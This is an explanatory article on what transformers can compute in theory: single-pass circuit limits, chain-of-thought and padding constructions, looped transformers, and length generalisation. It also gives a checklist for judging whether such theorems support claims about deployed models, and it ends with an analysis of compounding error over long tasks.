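Matching cells is difficult because a head that spreads its attention evenly produces an average instead of a sum, so cell 3 appears as 3/10 at the tenth token and as 3/20 at the twentieth. At token *i*, the construction also computes 1/*i*. For cell *h*, it then forms the vector (*h*/*i*, 1/*i*, −*h*/*i*, −1/*i*) and uses layer normalisation to rescale it to length 1. The rescaling cancels *i*, leaving a vector that depends only on *h*. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the cells are the same and less than 1 if they differ. An extra term in the attention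 score favours later tokens, so the head selects the most recent visit.

This works because the proof assumes average hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score, however small its lead. That lead can be tiny. The dot product is 0.99 for cells 2 and 3, but for cells 1,000 and 1,001 it is only half a trillionth below 1, which rounds to 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic. The proof also assumes a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation and a mask that stops each token from attending to itself.

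### One written state per swap

The five cups need much less than this, because the model only has to remember the current arrangement. If the vocabulary has one token for each of the 120 arrangements, the model can write one token after each swap. For the four swaps in the running example, it writes BACDE, BCADE, BCEDA and DCEBA.

To write BCEDA, the model needs the third swap and the previous arrangement, which is the token it has just written. It finds the swap by counting the arrangements written so far and looking in the prompt for the swap with the next number. The feed-forward network then looks up the new arrangement in a table. The table has 1,200 entries because there are 120 arrangements and ten ways to choose two places out of five. After the last swap, one more pass turns the final arrangement into a yes or a no.

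The procedure takes *n* + 1 tokens, and neither the table nor the number of layers grows with *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal prove the same for every regular language by having the transformer write down the state of the machine that recognises it.

Small trained models behave much as the theory suggests. Li and colleagues' transformers solved the cup problem when they could write intermediate steps and had more than a small minimum number of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports experiments on word problems for finite groups, which include the cup problem. Small transformers trained from scratch were fully accurate at every input length when they had a chain of intermediate steps, and their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the chain.

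### Softmax attention and low precision

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Proofs that transformers with unlimited chains of reasoning steps are Turing-complete long relied on hard attention, and it was unclear whether softmax attention could locate a Turing machine's head. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, avoid this problem by simulating a different kind of machine.

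A counter machine stores its data in a few counters instead of on a tape. It can raise or lower each counter and compare it with zero, which is enough to compute anything a Turing machine can. When a transformer simulates one, each token it writes names one of the machine's moves. A counter's value depends only on how often each move has occurred, not on the order of the moves, and softmax attention spread evenly over the text can count them. It gives each count divided by the length of the text, but this division doesn't change whether a combination of counts is positive, zero or negative.

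For example, the transformer checks whether a string contains an even number of *a*s by repeatedly writing "subtract 2" until its counter reaches zero. With four *a*s, it writes "subtract 2" twice and then accepts. With three, the counter goes from 3 to 1 to −1. No rule covers −1, so the transformer stops without accepting.

Counting alone cannot handle tasks that depend on order, such as recognising palindromes. For these, Jiang and colleagues add relative positional encodings, which adjust attention according to two tokens' positions relative to each other. The transformer first writes dummy tokens until the binary digits of the total text length match the positions of a particular letter in the input. It repeats this for each letter, and the counter machine then works on the resulting numbers. For an input of 20 letters, the text must grow to at least 2²¹ tokens, or about two million,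 before the counter machine can start. The theorem establishes what softmax transformers can do in principle, but the procedure is far too slow to use.

Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, found a method that uses softmax and needs far fewer resources. They encode positions as binary digits instead of fractions, which keeps attention scores well apart. For example, if the digits are +1 and −1, two identical ten-digit positions have a dot product of 10, while positions that differ in one digit have a dot product of 8, even if they are next to each other in the text. The drawback is that the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the text length.

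The table compares what each construction needs to imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine, leaving out constant factors:

| Construction | Attention | Depth | Width | Bits per number | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Average hard | Fixed | Fixed | log *t* | *t* |
| Li and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | log *t* | Fixed | *t* log *t* |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax | Fixed | Fixed | *t* | Exponential in *t* |
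| Brösamle and Eckstein | Softmax | log *t* | log *t* | log log *t* | *t* |

None of the softmax constructions combines a fixed network, low-precision numbers and a short chain of reasoning steps. But engineers build a model for some maximum length, so a network that grows slowly with that maximum is not far from normal practice. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for their construction up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They also note that rounding can break the earlier log-precision constructions at short lengths, even with 32-bit numbers.

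### Summarised reasoning

In an ordinary chain of thought, every token stays in the context, so the context grows with the running time of the computation. A model can instead stop at intervals, write a summary and continue from that alone. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that such a model can simulate a Turing machine with a context proportional to the machine's memory rather than its running time. The model still writes a number of tokens in total that is proportional to the running time.

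A search can take a very large number of steps while using little memory. A program that solves a Sudoku by trial and error may make a huge number of guesses, but at any moment it only has to store the 81 cells and the guesses it might need to undo.

Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to imitate this kind of search. With summaries that kept the context short, the models reliably solved very hard Sudokus. Models of the same size with an ordinary chain of thought failed beyond a certain context length. Making these models larger helped, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers had almost no effect. This fits the low-precision theory better than the log-precision theory, under which adding bits should help. But this is only one task, and the researchers say their theorems still overestimate what transformers learn.

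### Longer chains solve more problems

The results so far leave open whether a transformer can solve more problems with *n*² tokens than with *n*. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that it can. For any *r*(*n*) that is at least *n* and grows in a reasonably regular way, and for any ε above zero, CoT(*r*¹⁺ᵋ) contains every problem in CoT(*r*) and at least one more. For instance, some problems can be solved with about *n*¹·⁰¹ tokens but not with any constant multiple of *n*.

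Hierarchy theorems of this kind usually rest on diagonalisation. The proof defines a problem that every machine in the smaller class gets wrong on at least one input, by running the machine on that input and reversing its answer. This requires a universal machine that can simulate any other machine from its description. Le and colleagues see no clean way to define a universal transformer, so they use Turing machines as an intermediate step.

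A rough version of the hierarchy has a short proof. A Turing machine needs at most about *r*³ steps to simulate a transformer that writes *r* tokens. By the classical time hierarchy theorem, Turing machines can solve more problems in *r*⁹ steps than in *r*³. A transformer can simulate *r*⁹ machine steps by writing *r*⁹ tokens, so transformers can solve more problems with *r*⁹ tokens than with *r*.

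To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues lengthen the input with meaningless symbols, here called stars. Suppose, for contradiction, that *n*² tokens could solve no more than *n* tokens can. Take any problem that a transformer solves with *n*³ tokens:

1. To an input of 100 symbols, add 1,000 stars (in general, *n*¹·⁵ of them). The original solution takes 100³ = 1,000,000 tokens, which is about the square of the new length.
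2. By the supposition, some other transformer solves the lengthened problem with a number of tokens proportional to the new length, or about 1,000.
3. A final transformer takes the original 100 symbols, writes the 1,000 stars itself and then runs the faster solution. It uses a few thousand tokens in all, well within 100² = 10,000.

So *n*³ tokens could solve no more than *n*² tokens can, and so, by assumption, no more than *n* tokens can. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the rough hierarchy. Most of the technical work is in making transformers ignore the stars in the first step and write them in the third.

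The theorem assumes average hard attention and log precision but does not depend on any unproven conjecture. It implies that no fixed power of *n* gives a chain long enough for every problem in P. However, the proof does not identify an everyday task that needs the extra tokens, and the theorem does not establish whether a longer chain improves the answer to a particular question. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that longer chains are associated with lower accuracy on mathematical and scientific tasks. It is not known whether a similar hierarchy exists for chains shorter than *n*, or whether an extra factor of log *n* would be enough to solve more problems.

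### How many steps particular problems need

There are few lower bounds on the number of reasoning steps a transformer needs for specific problems. The main ones come from *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and hold for unique hard attention.

The proof starts from a stronger form of Hahn's result, in which fixing some of the input symbols leaves each vector dependent on at most *c* of the rest. With *L* layers and *H* heads per layer, fixing at most *c* × *H* × *L* more symbols then determines each token of the chain. If the chain is short compared with the input, the whole chain, including the answer, can be determined while many input symbols are still free. For parity, that answer would be wrong for some inputs, because flipping any free bit changes the correct answer. A chain for parity must therefore grow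 in proportion to the input.

The obvious method, writing the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, uses the fewest tokens possible up to a constant factor, but that factor can be large. In a network with 100 layers of 100 heads, *H* × *L* is 10,000, so the argument guarantees a minimum of only about one written token for every 10,000 × *c* input bits.

By the same reasoning, regular languages in AC0 need no chain of thought under unique hard attention, and all others need one whose length is proportional to the input length. The cups problem belongs to the second group whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

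Multiplying numbers and finding a median also require chains at least proportional in length to the input. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning*, deciding whether a path joins two points in a network without cycles takes at least about *E* log *V* tokens, where *E* is the number of links and *V* the number of points. This too is proportional to the input's length, since naming the two ends of each link takes about 2 log *V* bits. For each of these problems, Amiri and colleagues found a chain whose length is within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound.

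These bounds don't apply to softmax attention, at least for parity, which two softmax layers can compute without intermediate steps. Trained softmax models still seem to need many steps. Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and had them write the running parity only once every *k* bits. The models succeeded only when *k* was about 3 or less.

Written steps help trained models with parity and multiplication, probably because the steps make a solution easier to learn. Both problems are inside TC0, so this complicates a common rule of thumb, which *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* adopts as a hypothesis, that written steps should not help on problems in that class.

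### Padding and pause tokens

Some of the benefit of a reasoning chain might come from having more positions to compute at, regardless of the tokens' content. Researchers test this with padding tokens, also called pause tokens, which are blanks or dots added after the prompt. Because these tokens are fixed in advance, the network processes them all in parallel in one pass. They add positions for computation but no extra layers.

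London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, show how a transformer can use blank positions to simulate a circuit. Each blank position represents one gate or one wire between gates. In one transformer layer, each wire position copies the value of the gate it comes from. In the next, each gate position combines the values on its incoming wires, so two transformer layers compute one layer of the circuit. With polynomially many blanks, fixed precision and vectors whose length grows with log *n*, a transformer of fixed depth computes exactly the problems in AC0. With log precision, it computes exactly those in TC0.

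In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) use a different method to show that transformers with blanks can solve every problem in TC0. Their transformers have vectors of fixed length and use average hard attention. The proof relies on the fact that logical formulas with a "for most positions" operator can describe every problem in TC0. For an input of *n* symbols, a formula with *k* variables requires *n*ᵏ blanks, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With 100 symbols and three variables, the transformer needs a million blanks.

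A single pass is limited to TC0, and adding blanks lets a model use all of TC0 but nothing beyond it. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no polynomial number of blanks is enough to track five cups through swap sequences of every length, whereas *n* + 1 written tokens are. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that replacing a chain with anything that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler tokens or a restatement of the question, caps accuracy at a level set by the task. For the most serial tasks, that level is chance. Any chain that exceeds that level must contain tokens that build on one another over a number of steps that grows with the input.

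Experiments with blank tokens have had mixed results. London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers learned parity with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them. Amiri and colleagues found that dots helped much less with parity than written steps did, even when the dots far outnumbered the input bits. London and Kanade also describe earlier work on language models, in which training with up to 50 pause tokens raised scores on question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, but replacing a model's written reasoning with dots lowered its performance.

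### Looping

A looped transformer passes its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. This adds serial steps, as a chain of thought does, but the intermediate results are vectors rather than text.

Xu and Sato compare chain of thought with looping by treating a computation as a network of small operations. A chain of thought carries out one operation at a time, so the number of tokens grows with the total number of operations. A loop carries out every operation whose inputs are ready in the same round, so the number of rounds grows with the longest path through the network. For a million cup swaps, a chain that writes each arrangement takes about a million tokens, while a loop that combines neighbouring swaps in pairs takes about twenty rounds. The loop has less memory, however, because its number of positions is fixed while a chain adds one with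 every token.

Padding removes this disadvantage. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) describes a looped padded transformer by its network, its number of loops and its number of blanks, the last two of which can grow with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that with polynomially many blanks and about (log *n*)ᵈ loops, such a transformer solves exactly the problems in TCᵈ, a class like TC0 but with circuits of depth (log *n*)ᵈ. With *d* = 1, the class already includes the cups problem, evaluating logical formulas and finding paths in networks. A polynomially long chain of thought can also solve problems that are complete for P, such as computing the output of any given circuit, but these looped transformers cannot do so for any fixed *d* unless all of P can be solved quickly in parallel.

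When both are limited to the same small number of steps, looped transformers are probably more powerful than chain of thought. Xu and Sato show that roughly (log *n*)² loops, or about 400 for a million-token input, are enough to pair up items from two groups when only some pairings are allowed, or to check a string against a fixed grammar. Under standard conjectures, a chain of thought of that length is not enough for these tasks. Xu and Sato also include solving systems of linear equations among their examples, which Merrill and Sabharwal had earlier called complete for P. But ordinary linear systems have fast parallel algorithms, so they are a poor example of an inherently serial problem.

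Chain of thought has an advantage over looped transformers when the task is to draw a random sample, such as picking one of a puzzle's solutions so that each is nearly equally likely. A model that samples its tokens can choose one part of the solution at random, which leaves a smaller puzzle of the same kind. The looped transformers that Xu and Sato study have no source of randomness. Xu and Sato also show that even a weak chain-of-thought model can do the task if it combines the answers from several chains.

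## How to tell whether a theorem applies to a deployed model

Seven questions catch most bad inferences from a theorem to a deployed model. A safety claim that fails one of them may still be true, but it needs an additional assumption that the theorem doesn't supply and that someone must defend on other grounds.

### 1. Does the theorem concern one pass, a full generation or a system with tools?

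The TC0 limit covers a single forward pass. A deployed model may run thousands of passes on a hard question, and it can track the five cups by writing about one token per swap. An agent that can run code needs to write even fewer tokens, because a ten-line program can read the swaps from a file and update a list, however many swaps there are.

The result that transformers are in TC0 limits what a model can compute in a single pass, so it doesn't show that an agent that can write and run a program can't keep track of a long series of changes. The agent may still misread a file or fail to write the program, but the theorem doesn't address those failures. The single-pass limits do apply to a safety filter that outputs one token, "allow" or "block", so it is a mistake to credit the filter with the power of a model that reasons at length.

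### 2. Do its attention and precision match the model's?

Under Hahn's bound for softmax attention, changing one of *n* input symbols moves the final vector by at most about 1/*n*. Hahn and Rofin (2024) point out in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that the first symbol is also only one of *n*, so the bound would make it hard to tell whether a string starts with a 1, although transformers learn that task easily.

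The 1/*n* bound leaves out layer normalisation, which deployed models have. Layer normalisation can rescale a difference of size 1/*n* back to full size, and Chiang and Cholak used this in 2022 to build a transformer that computes parity. The bound therefore doesn't prove that a commercial model can't compute parity. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that, depending on how the theorist models it, layer normalisation can drastically change what a transformer computes, so the checklist should include layer normalisation along with attention and precision.

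### 3. Does it show that suitable weights exist, or that none do?

The theorem that transformers with a chain of thought are Turing-complete covers only the weights in its proof, which a mathematician chose by hand. It doesn't show that a trained model can carry out any plan if it thinks for long enough.

People make the reverse mistake when they conclude from a trained transformer's failure at a task that no weights can do it. For parity, we know that some weights can.

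### 4. Does it hold only as inputs grow without limit?

A lookup circuit can compute any yes/no function on inputs of one fixed length, using one AND gate for each input whose answer is yes. With ten possible swaps at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of 50 swaps. The lookup circuit for "does cup A end at place 5?" therefore needs about 2 × 10⁴⁹ AND gates. That is one for every six or seven atoms in the Earth, so nobody could build it, but the circuit is only three gates deep. A limit on depth therefore can't rule out a task at one fixed length unless it comes with a limit on size.

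Combining neighbouring swaps in pairs takes far fewer layers. If each round takes two layers, a 64-layer model can do 32 rounds, enough to combine 2³², or about 4.3 billion, swaps. Fifty swaps need six rounds, or twelve layers. If a 64-layer model fails at 50 swaps, the cause is probably something other than the TC0 limit, such as its training.

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. It assumes two layers per round and ignores width (whether the vectors and attention heads are large enough for each round's computation).

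The unconditional limit on chains of lookups is even further from practice. According to the calculation in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, the theorem guarantees failure for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, only on prompts of at least about 10 to the power 10³⁴ tokens.

### 5. Does it concern the worst input or typical ones?

In Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and if P and NP differ, no efficient method solves this kind of problem on every network. He adds that even so, software and neural nets could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about".

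Scheduling is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), but this doesn't show that an AI scheduler will fail on a hospital's rota. NP-hardness implies only that, if P ≠ NP, every efficient method fails on some rotas. Predicting failure requires separate evidence that the hospital's rotas are among them, and people have long managed to schedule hospitals, which suggests they may not be.

### 6. Does it rest on an unproved conjecture?

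Until October 2026, a safety case could cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-way ORs joined by ANDs can be true. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every 3-SAT algorithm takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on formulas with *n* variables. An OpenAI algorithm takes fewer. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as roughly 2 to the power *n* log log *n*/√(log *n*), with a constant factor in the exponent.

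Every claim of the form "this check provably takes exponential time, assuming the hypothesis" lost its proof that week. Such claims should no longer say "provably", but losing the proof didn't make them false, as Fortnow notes, and the best known methods for some of these problems are as slow as before.

The fourth question also applies to the refutation. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent at 65,536 variables is exactly *n*, the same as for trying every assignment. At a million variables, it is about 97% of *n*.

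Readers can also mistake a new proof for the one a claim needs. The November proof that VP and VNP differ is about circuits that add and multiply numbers. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, and the separation doesn't carry over to those. The proof doesn't support the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

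### 7. Does it bind people and ordinary computers equally?

To prove that P and NP differ, Fortnow writes, someone would have to show that no efficient algorithm, including a neural network with any possible weights, can solve problems like the Facebook one. Such a limit would also apply to spreadsheets, and nobody has evidence that people can escape it. NP-hardness is therefore not a reason to keep a task with human staff, though they may well be the better choice for other reasons.

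The TC0 limit does single out a type of machine, since a person with a pencil can follow the cups through any number of swaps and a single forward pass probably can't. But a fair comparison should give both the same chance to write down intermediate steps. A person who glances at 50 swaps and answers at once will also do badly, and a model with a chain of thought can record where the cups are after each swap.

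### Why parity is hard to train

The theorems help least with training, and parity is the best-understood case. Researchers repeatedly find that transformers struggle to learn parity and that solutions learned on short strings fail on longer ones. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time, learn parity easily and still compute it correctly on longer strings. Parity is well inside TC0, so circuit classes can't explain the difference.

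Hahn and Rofin's explanation uses a quantity called average sensitivity. A string's sensitivity is the number of symbols that would change the answer if flipped one at a time, and average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of that length. For strings of 100 bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 100, because every flip changes the answer. The average is 1 for "Is the first bit a 1?" and about 8 for majority, where a single flip matters only when the 0s and 1s are almost balanced.

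Attention dilutes each symbol to about 1/*n* of the total, so a network that computes parity has to magnify tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a vector by the spread of its entries, which is close to zero when the entries are nearly equal. Hahn and Rofin proved that, for weights of a given size, the average squared magnification needed for parity grows at least as fast as √*n*, up to a logarithmic factor. Their bound requires no such growth for the first-bit task or, on average, for majority.

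Errors in the weights are magnified in the same way. Suppose a transformer computes parity, answering +1 or −1, and you change its weights by a tiny random amount. If its vectors are wide compared with the number of layers, the expected squared change in the output on long enough strings is at least close to 1, the same change as replacing every answer with 0, midway between the two. The weights that compute parity are therefore isolated points, and nearby weights compute much less sensitive functions. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts weights in small steps towards lower error, so it has little chance of settling on such a point.

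This theorem also concerns long inputs, but Hahn and Rofin measured the effect in trained networks as well. As they lengthened the training strings, small changes to the weights hurt performance on parity more, while the effect on majority did not change significantly.

The problem disappears when the model writes intermediate steps, because each new step then depends only on the previous running parity and one new bit.

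### Whether training carries over to longer inputs

A model that learned from 30-step chains of thought may still fail when a problem needs 60 steps. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, studied when a learned chain of thought keeps working at greater lengths. Their main theorem changes how one should interpret the result that transformers can solve every problem in P if they can write polynomially many steps.

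C-RASP is a small programming language whose programs count how many earlier positions meet some condition and then compare the counts. A typical line checks whether there have been more *a*s than *b*s so far. The theory behind it describes an idealised learner that sees every example up to some length and picks the simplest fixed-precision transformer that fits them all. If a task has a C-RASP program, this learner also gets longer inputs right once its training examples are long enough. Real training is messier, but the theory has predicted experiments well, in that transformers tend to handle longer inputs on tasks with a C-RASP program and fail on tasks without one.

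Kraus and colleagues proved that if C-RASP can express every step of a chain of thought for some problem, the problem is in TC0. The theorem assumes a fixed vocabulary and standard ways of encoding position. For any problem outside TC0, there are therefore infinitely many training lengths at which the idealised learner fails on some longer input. For every length, there are weights that track five cups with a chain of thought, but if TC0 and NC1 differ, this theory gives no guarantee that training on short sequences will find them.

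The trouble comes from copying text that contains repeats and from finding the most recent entry about a particular item, which is how the standard simulation of a Turing machine looks up what is on its tape. For copying, Kraus and colleagues put a unique marker next to each item, so that the model can look up an item by its marker. For finding the most recent entry, they record changes instead of values. If a cell starts at 0 and its log contains "0 to 1, 1 to 0, 0 to 1", there are two changes to 1 and one change back, so the cell now holds 1. The model only has to count the changes, whatever order they appear in.

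If the vocabulary of signposts grows with the input, chains in this format can simulate any Turing machine, and the idealised learner generalises them to longer inputs. Real models have fixed vocabularies, but a model with a context window of *N* tokens needs only *N*/2 signposts, so a large enough fixed vocabulary would be sufficient.

To test this, the researchers trained transformers of 25 million parameters on sequences of up to 30 or 50 tokens and tested them at up to twice the length. On parity, the usual chain of thought failed at longer lengths, while a chain based on changes worked at double the training length. On the five-cup problem, signposts alone worked up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding change records improved on that. The results come from the three runs that scored best on validation data that included longer inputs, so a typical run was probably worse. Success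 at double the training length also doesn't show that a method works at every length.

The format also mattered for off-the-shelf models. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen-2.5-7B five worked examples each, then tested them on cup problems and logical formulas of length 10 to 30. Numbered signposts generally raised accuracy, especially on longer problems. Without them, the models sometimes scored below random guessing because they stopped following the instructions. The weights were the same with and without signposts, so a model's failure on 30 swaps with one prompt is weak evidence about what even that model can do.

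### When rewards produce step-by-step reasoning

Many developers now train reasoning with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* analyses this kind of training on a simple task. The prompt gives a starting point and lists, in scrambled order, the links of two separate chains of *n* points each. The model has to name the endpoint of the chain that contains the starting point. It may write any number of other points first, and its run ends when it writes either chain's endpoint, so guessing is right half the time.

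The obvious solution is to follow the links forward one at a time. But a model that moves back and forth along the correct chain, taking arbitrarily long, would earn almost the same reward. The researchers proved that training still finds the direct method if a fixed share of the examples start within a few links of the end. The time needed grows like *n*², and the trained model also handles starting points much further away.

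If every example starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, training achieves almost nothing, even after a time exponential in *n*. An untrained model that starts so far back almost always makes a stray jump before it reaches an endpoint. After a jump, it is equally likely to reach either endpoint, so the reward carries almost no information about which steps were good.

These proofs cover a one-layer transformer with simplified attention, and they assume that the model already leans slightly towards moving forward. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, to solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15:

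| Difficulty of training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| 15 only | 52.9% |
| 1 to 15 | 96.2% |
| 1 to 10 | 91.6% |

The model trained only on problems up to level 10 scored almost 39 points higher than the one trained only on problems at the test level. Training only on very easy problems didn't work either. On a version of the task with a single chain of variables, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as following the efficient step-by-step method.

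The paper also proves that the chain task requires written steps, assuming log precision and that TC0 and NC1 differ. For each fixed number of layers, the proof shows that accuracy without written steps stays below 100% by some constant on some chain length and some mix of starting points. The constant could be tiny. A developer therefore can't infer from this proof that a model with good scores must have written its reasoning down.

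In the Qwen result, changing the data changed accuracy by more than 40 points while the architecture stayed the same. This fits poorly with a 2026 survey. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* says failures at discrete reasoning arise from "fundamental architectural properties, not merely from training or data deficiencies". The survey also describes written steps as only partial relief from the architecture's inherent bounds, but the circuit limits apply to a single pass as inputs grow. Once a model can write enough steps, the remaining obstacles for problems in P are the compute those steps require and the difficulty of learning them.

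The survey's argument is stronger on learning, because Hahn and Rofin derive a training failure on parity from the architecture itself. The failure therefore involves both architecture and training. This doesn't mean parity needs a new architecture, since existing transformers can solve it by writing out intermediate steps.

### Experiments on the serial bottleneck

If a single pass can do only so many dependent steps, accuracy without written reasoning should fall as a question needs more of them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* tests this on three open models and five benchmarks. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics problems, MMLU and ARC-Challenge mostly test knowledge, and HumanEval asks for short programs. In one condition, the models had to answer directly, usually within 32 tokens. In the other they could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy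 without and then with written reasoning, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

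Written reasoning added 54 to 68 points in mathematics and at most 5 on the knowledge tests. Within benchmarks, accuracy without written reasoning fell steadily as the number of dependent steps rose, while accuracy with it stayed about level. This pattern is better evidence for a serial bottleneck than the difference between mathematics and knowledge tests, because it compares questions of the same kind.

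The study doesn't confirm the theorems. It classes GSM8K as P-complete, but GSM8K problems take only two to eight steps of arithmetic. A fixed-depth circuit can do each step, and chaining eight such circuits gives another fixed-depth circuit, so the whole benchmark is in TC0. The complexity classes therefore don't predict the gap between mathematics and general knowledge.

The labels were also questionable. A separate language model that classified the questions agreed with them only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.29, against a target of 0.7). "Direct" answers of up to 32 tokens also allow up to 32 passes through the model, and the high ARC scores may partly reflect questions that the models saw in training. A serial bottleneck also doesn't explain why the smallest model lost 29 points on HumanEval when it wrote out its reasoning.

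An older experiment that the study cites is evidence against another possible explanation for the gap in mathematics, that models have had little practice at answering directly. In that experiment, from the paper that introduced GSM8K, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 5.2% when fine-tuned to give only the final answer, compared with 20.6% when it wrote out the steps. So there seems to be a practical limit on serial work in one pass, and it can show up within eight steps of arithmetic. No current theorem predicts where the limit lies, so anyone whose safety case for a model depends on it has to measure it on that model.

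## What the theorems say about error rates over long tasks

A limit result implies only that a network gives at least one wrong answer at some input length, so it doesn't give an error rate. A network could fail on just one of the 10⁵⁰ sequences of 50 swaps. Testing a billion random sequences a second for the age of the universe would then have less than a 1 in 10²³ chance of finding that sequence.

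Getting an error rate takes a further argument, and one exists for the five cups when each move can be any of the 120 rearrangements. Any sequence of moves can be disguised by inserting a random rearrangement after every move, undoing it just before the next move, and merging each move with its new neighbours. The disguised sequence is uniformly random, and the original answer can be recovered from its answer. If shallow circuits were right on at least two thirds of random sequences at every length, running them on many disguised versions of a sequence and taking a majority vote on the recovered answers would give shallow circuits that are right on every sequence. So if TC0 and NC1 differ (in the version that allows circuits without a simple generating rule), a single forward pass must get more than a third of random sequences wrong at some lengths. The argument doesn't identify those lengths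 or cover a model that writes intermediate steps.

### The compounding-error formula

The claim that language models fail at long tasks usually rests on a much simpler argument than these theorems. If a model errs with probability *e* at each step, it completes *n* steps without an error with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularised this argument in talks in 2023. He treated each token as a step and concluded that models which write one token at a time can't be fixed without a major redesign.

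The chance of completing a task without an error falls quickly as the number of steps grows. With a 5% error rate per step, the chance of 13 correct steps in a row is 0.95¹³, or about 0.51. With a 1% error rate, the chance of 100 correct steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a small per-step error rate *e*, the chance of success drops to one half after roughly 0.69/*e* steps.

The formula uses no facts about transformers. It applies equally to a bookkeeper who gets one entry in a hundred wrong, yet bookkeepers produce correct accounts because they check that the columns balance. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion about long tasks also assumes that errors are independent, that they occur at a constant rate, and that the model never recovers from one.

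Whether or not errors are independent, the chance of an error-free run is the product of the chances of getting each step right given that all earlier steps were right. The formula also assumes that these conditional chances are the same at every step and on every task. Suppose a model never errs on 90% of its tasks and errs on 10% of steps in the rest. Its average error rate is 1% per step, but it completes 100 steps without error about 90% of the time, while the formula gives 37%.

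If a model goes wrong with probability *e* at each step and gets back on track with probability *r*, its success rate settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*) instead of decaying to zero. With a 1% error rate, it settles at 91% if the recovery rate is 10%, and at 9% if the recovery rate is 0.1%. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives a more careful version of the compounding argument, which allows a wrong intermediate result to turn into a right one by luck. It concludes that failure becomes nearly certain, but only if such recoveries are much rarer than errors. It is plausible that they are for a model multiplying long numbers without checking its work, but much less plausible for an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again.

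Counting tokens as steps makes the premises even harder to believe. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and gets the right answer 90% of the time must have an effective error rate of about two in a million per token. Most mistakes in such a text don't matter or get corrected later.

### What a check does to the formula

Suppose the model errs on 1% of steps, a check catches 99% of those errors, and the model then redoes the step correctly. The remaining error rate is 0.01% per step, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.99 that all steps are correct over 100 steps and 0.90 over 1,000.

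| Errors caught | Error left per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically 0 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Even with checking, the chance of completing a task without error decays exponentially with the task's length. But a check that catches 99% of errors lets a model handle tasks a hundred times longer with the same chance of success, which is often enough.

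This calculation assumes that the check misses errors at random. If one error in ten comes from a misreading that the check shares, repeating the check will never catch those errors, and the remaining error rate can't fall below 0.1%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Experiments give mixed support to the premises. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. It then receives words in batches and has to keep a running total of their numbers.

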